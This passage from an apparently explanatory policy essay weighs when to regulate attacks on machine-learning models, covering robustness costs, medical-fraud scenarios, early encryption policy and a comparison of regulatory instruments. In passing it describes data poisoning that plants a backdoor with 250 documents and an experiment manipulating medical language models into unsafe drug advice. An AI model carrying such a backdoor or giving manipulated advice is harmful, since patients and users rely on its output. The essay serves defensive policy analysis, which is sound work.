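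That example is about record-keeping, not security, and it affected far more than one model. The maker of Cylance, by contrast, fixed its malware detector with an update. Some organisations preferred to skip the 1990 codes and wait for the next edition, which shows that early adopters can end up paying for the change twice. The argument is strongest for products that are hard to update, such as software built into hospital systems, and weakest for a chatbot that its developer can change overnight.

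The third argument is that companies do not bear all the harm from insecure models. If an attacker fools a company's model and a stranger suffers the loss, the company has too little reason to prevent the attack.

In the earlier example, with a 95% accurate model and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the equation from Raff and colleagues implies that the owner would give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for a robust model. If each successful attack also did nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the owner, while ordinary errors harmed only the owner, a sacrifice of up to about 8.7 points would be worthwhile, counting everyone's losses.

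But ordinary errors often hurt outsiders too. If a hospital's patients bear 90% of the harm from misread scans, whether or not an attacker caused the error, the limit goes back to 0.95 points. Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for a robust model only if they bear a larger share of the harm from attacks than of the harm from ordinary errors.

### Why most companies may not need a robust model

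Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models, partly because these models are less accurate. Training one can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and a company that retrains every quarter has to repeat that extra computation each time.

They also think most attacks are unlikely because attackers have easier options. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers to alter a scan could change the written diagnosis instead. Malware authors can disguise their programs with widely available "packing" tools, without studying the detector's model.

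They rate evasion as realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. They consider attacks that need full knowledge impractical, and most poisoning unrealistic. These ratings are their own judgement, and the one on poisoning has held up least well. It assumes attackers would have to change a lot of data, but in the later experiment by Anthropic and its partners, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The ratings don't cover prompt injection.

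Their best evidence is a review of eight cases that people have described as real-world attacks. In most of them, they found a cheaper safeguard outside the model or a practical obstacle for the attacker:

| Case | Safeguard or obstacle |
|---|---|
| Face-recognition fraud at the Shanghai tax office | Officials could have required fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person |
| A sound that fools a voice check | The service could accept calls only from registered phones |
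| A printed sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition | The sticker is obvious and may attract attention |
| Copying a translation service by querying it | The test covered one pair of languages, and copying the whole service would mean repeating it over 5,000 times |
| Evasion of Proofpoint's spam filter | The other parts of the email defence still worked |

Raff and colleagues also suggest several general safeguards. A company can digitally sign each training example together with its label, so that later tampering can be detected. It can require users to register with a credit card before they query the model, or replace the model regularly so that an attack prepared against the old version may fail.

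Experts can also check a random sample of the model's answers. If they check 3,000 and find no attack, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the share of attacks is at most 0.1%, provided that the experts would have recognised one.

Registration annoys customers, and signing data does not help if it was already poisoned. Still, such measures usually cost less than building a robust model, and some also protect against ordinary crime.

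Raff and colleagues recommend robust models in some cases. Governments and their suppliers face hostile states with enormous resources, and criminals can gain a lot by attacking banks. A company whose models go into many customers' products could expose all of them at once. Robustness also makes sense for software that attackers can take apart on their own computers, such as Cylance, and for a company that has already lost its data or model to thieves.

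They expect this list to grow because, as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Their argument is mostly about priorities and timing.

### Other costs of early rules

A rule may require a defence that does not exist, such as one that makes an image classifier reliably resist altered inputs. If strict, the rule would ban useful products or encourage companies to overstate in their paperwork what their systems can do. Regulators can avoid this by asking companies to limit the damage from a successful attack instead.

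Rules on unusual attacks can also take time away from ordinary security. In one of the eight cases, a badly configured web service exposed a facial recognition company's code and training data to anyone on the internet. Attackers could have used them to prepare the most powerful kind of evasion. The company needed to fix the configuration first, and a rule that sent its engineers to work on adversarial training instead would have made matters worse. Rules about access controls or records of training data avoid this problem because they help against both unusual and ordinary attacks.

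Regulation burdens small companies more because some costs don't depend on size. A €50,000 security assessment would cost 5% of revenue for a company with sales of €1 million, but 0.005% for one with €1 billion. However, Fatima points out that start-ups are more likely to be vulnerable, partly because they rely on data from others and have less money for defences. Exempting small companies would therefore leave some of the weakest systems unprotected. Fatima prefers to give them practical help, which moves some of the cost to taxpayers.

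### The case of medical fraud

Medicine is a useful test of these arguments because experts disagree about the risk of attacks there. Raff and colleagues think attacking a hospital's models currently takes too much effort for too little reward, and criminals prefer ransomware. Researchers at Harvard and MIT thought medicine could be one of the first fields to see real attacks.

In their 2018 experiments, Finlayson and colleagues trained three image classifiers modelled on leading published systems, one each for detecting diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. They then altered the images, either with changes too small to see or with a visible patch. In some tests they imitated a black-box attacker by computing the changes on a separate model of the same design.

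| Images | Accuracy, eye disease | Accuracy, collapsed lung | Accuracy, skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, attacker knows the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, prepared on another model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, prepared on another model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

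The last row shows that covering part of the picture does much less damage than a calculated patch. The results establish that such models are vulnerable, but the researchers attacked only their own models, and the attack carried over more easily from one to another because they shared a design. In a more demanding test that Raff and colleagues cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time.

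*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, discusses motives for such attacks. It puts medical fraud at $250 billion and describes how such fraud might develop. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a model classifies it as cancerous. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit a picture of another patient's mole. If the insurer starts checking whose mole it is, the dermatologist might instead alter the right patient's picture in ways people can't see.

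This scenario is a good answer to the claim that attackers have easier options. Because the dermatologist takes the picture, they don't have to break into anything. Changing the written diagnosis instead would not persuade an insurer that relies on the image.

Other people could have motives too. A drug company might alter scans taken after treatment to make its trial succeed, and an insurer might alter eye images to avoid paying for surgery. A doctor might add certain phrases to a patient's record to stop an algorithm from refusing a painkiller the patient badly needs.

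In 2019 the researchers knew of no mathematically calculated attacks in health care. They pointed instead to cruder behaviour, such as billing for a more expensive service than the patient received. This shows that people have a motive to manipulate the system but can often do so without mathematics. More recent evidence still comes from experiments. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), researchers manipulated language models into recommending ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease.

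### When to intervene

The *Science* article discusses the "procrastination principle" from the early internet. The internet's designers left many problems for users to solve later, which kept the network simple and flexible. Applied to medical AI, the principle suggests waiting until the technology and the rules for using it have settled. According to Finlayson and colleagues, acting early could produce safer systems, but it could also commit regulators to the wrong threat model and slow useful work.

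They opposed keeping vulnerable models out of medicine until the models were resilient, because that could take a long time and patients would lose the benefits. As a smaller step, they suggested storing a hash of each image when the camera takes it, so investigators could tell if someone changed the file later.

The measure is fairly cheap where hospitals already have suitable computer systems, and it would also reveal ordinary tampering. But it cannot detect a patch stuck to the camera lens, as the 2018 paper notes, or a doctor deliberately tilting the camera to fool the model.

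*Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) objected to both procrastination and hashes. Doctors sometimes adjust what they enter to correct a computer's mistake, and Slee feared that hashes would prevent this. The objection is stronger against rules that treat every attempt to influence a model as an attack than against hashes, since a hash of a photograph would not stop a doctor from choosing different billing codes.

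Slee's point about procrastination is more persuasive. If a hospital buys a model before anyone has worked out what it will cost to supervise and protect, the model looks cheaper than it is, and the vendor benefits from the error. To address this, a regulator could make vendors estimate those costs before a sale, without requiring any particular defence.

Governments acted early on encryption. Large quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption, do not exist yet, but the White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) warns that enemies could collect data now and decrypt it later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the federal deadline for switching to new methods from 2035 to 2030. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI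 models, they had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, though not in the new US standards. The early work therefore gave people something to switch to when a different threat appeared. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) calls panic "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades", which supports the argument that acting late costs more. But the comparison with machine learning is limited. Stolen data can do harm years later, whereas a sticker invented in 2030 cannot fool a car in 2026, and only a dormant backdoor poses a similar delayed risk. Governments also had replacements ready for the old encryption, while nobody has an equivalent for a vulnerable classifier. Even the replacements may not last, since Anthropic now has slightly less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of them. Requiring systems that owners can easily update is therefore safer than relying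 on one defence.

### Choosing an instrument

Because the probability of attacks is unknown, it helps to compare policies by what they would cost if the attacks never became common. The table lists the policies roughly from cheapest to most expensive, although the order depends on how a government designs each one.

| Instrument | Cost if attacks stay rare | Main weakness if attacks become common |
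|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Officials' time, and the time of companies that follow it | Careless companies can ignore it |
| Incident reporting | Running the system and handling trivial reports | It does not stop attacks and misses those that nobody notices |
| Purchasing conditions | Higher prices for the government | They protect only what the government buys, unless suppliers improve all their products |
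| Liability | Insurance and legal advice | Victims may be unable to prove what happened |
| Sector rules | Compliance costs in a few industries | Attackers can turn to other industries |
| General duties | Compliance costs across the economy | The wording may be too vague to produce good defences |

Incident reporting can be worthwhile even if attacks are fairly unlikely. Suppose a reporting system costs 1 and gives enough warning to cut the cost of acting late from 40 to 30. Reporting is then better than waiting if the probability that attacks become common is above 10%, and better than the early rule that costs 10 if that probability is below 30%. This result depends on the warning arriving in time, which is doubtful for attacks that victims rarely notice.

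Purchasing conditions are easy to reverse, because the government can leave them out of the next contract. Otto reports that new purchases for United States national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January. For AI, a defence ministry could require records of where a model came from before requiring it to resist every kind of altered image.

Under liability rules, companies pay damages only if someone suffers harm, which seems to suit an uncertain threat. But a patient harmed by a hospital's model would have to show that an attacker fooled it and that its maker had been careless. The company usually has the evidence, and a small developer may not have the money to pay. Courts also need some idea of what a careful maker would have done. Guidance can provide this, so it may have more effect alongside liability than by itself.

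Sector rules are easier to justify where attackers have a strong motive, where an attack would harm outsiders much more than an ordinary error, or where the product is hard to update. Payment systems and some government systems meet at least one of these conditions, but many other systems meet none. About 37% of practitioners in the 2023 survey did not let outsiders query their models at all. A general duty to defend against black-box evasion would cost their companies money and bring them almost no benefit, unless it let them show in a page or two that the attack did not apply to them.
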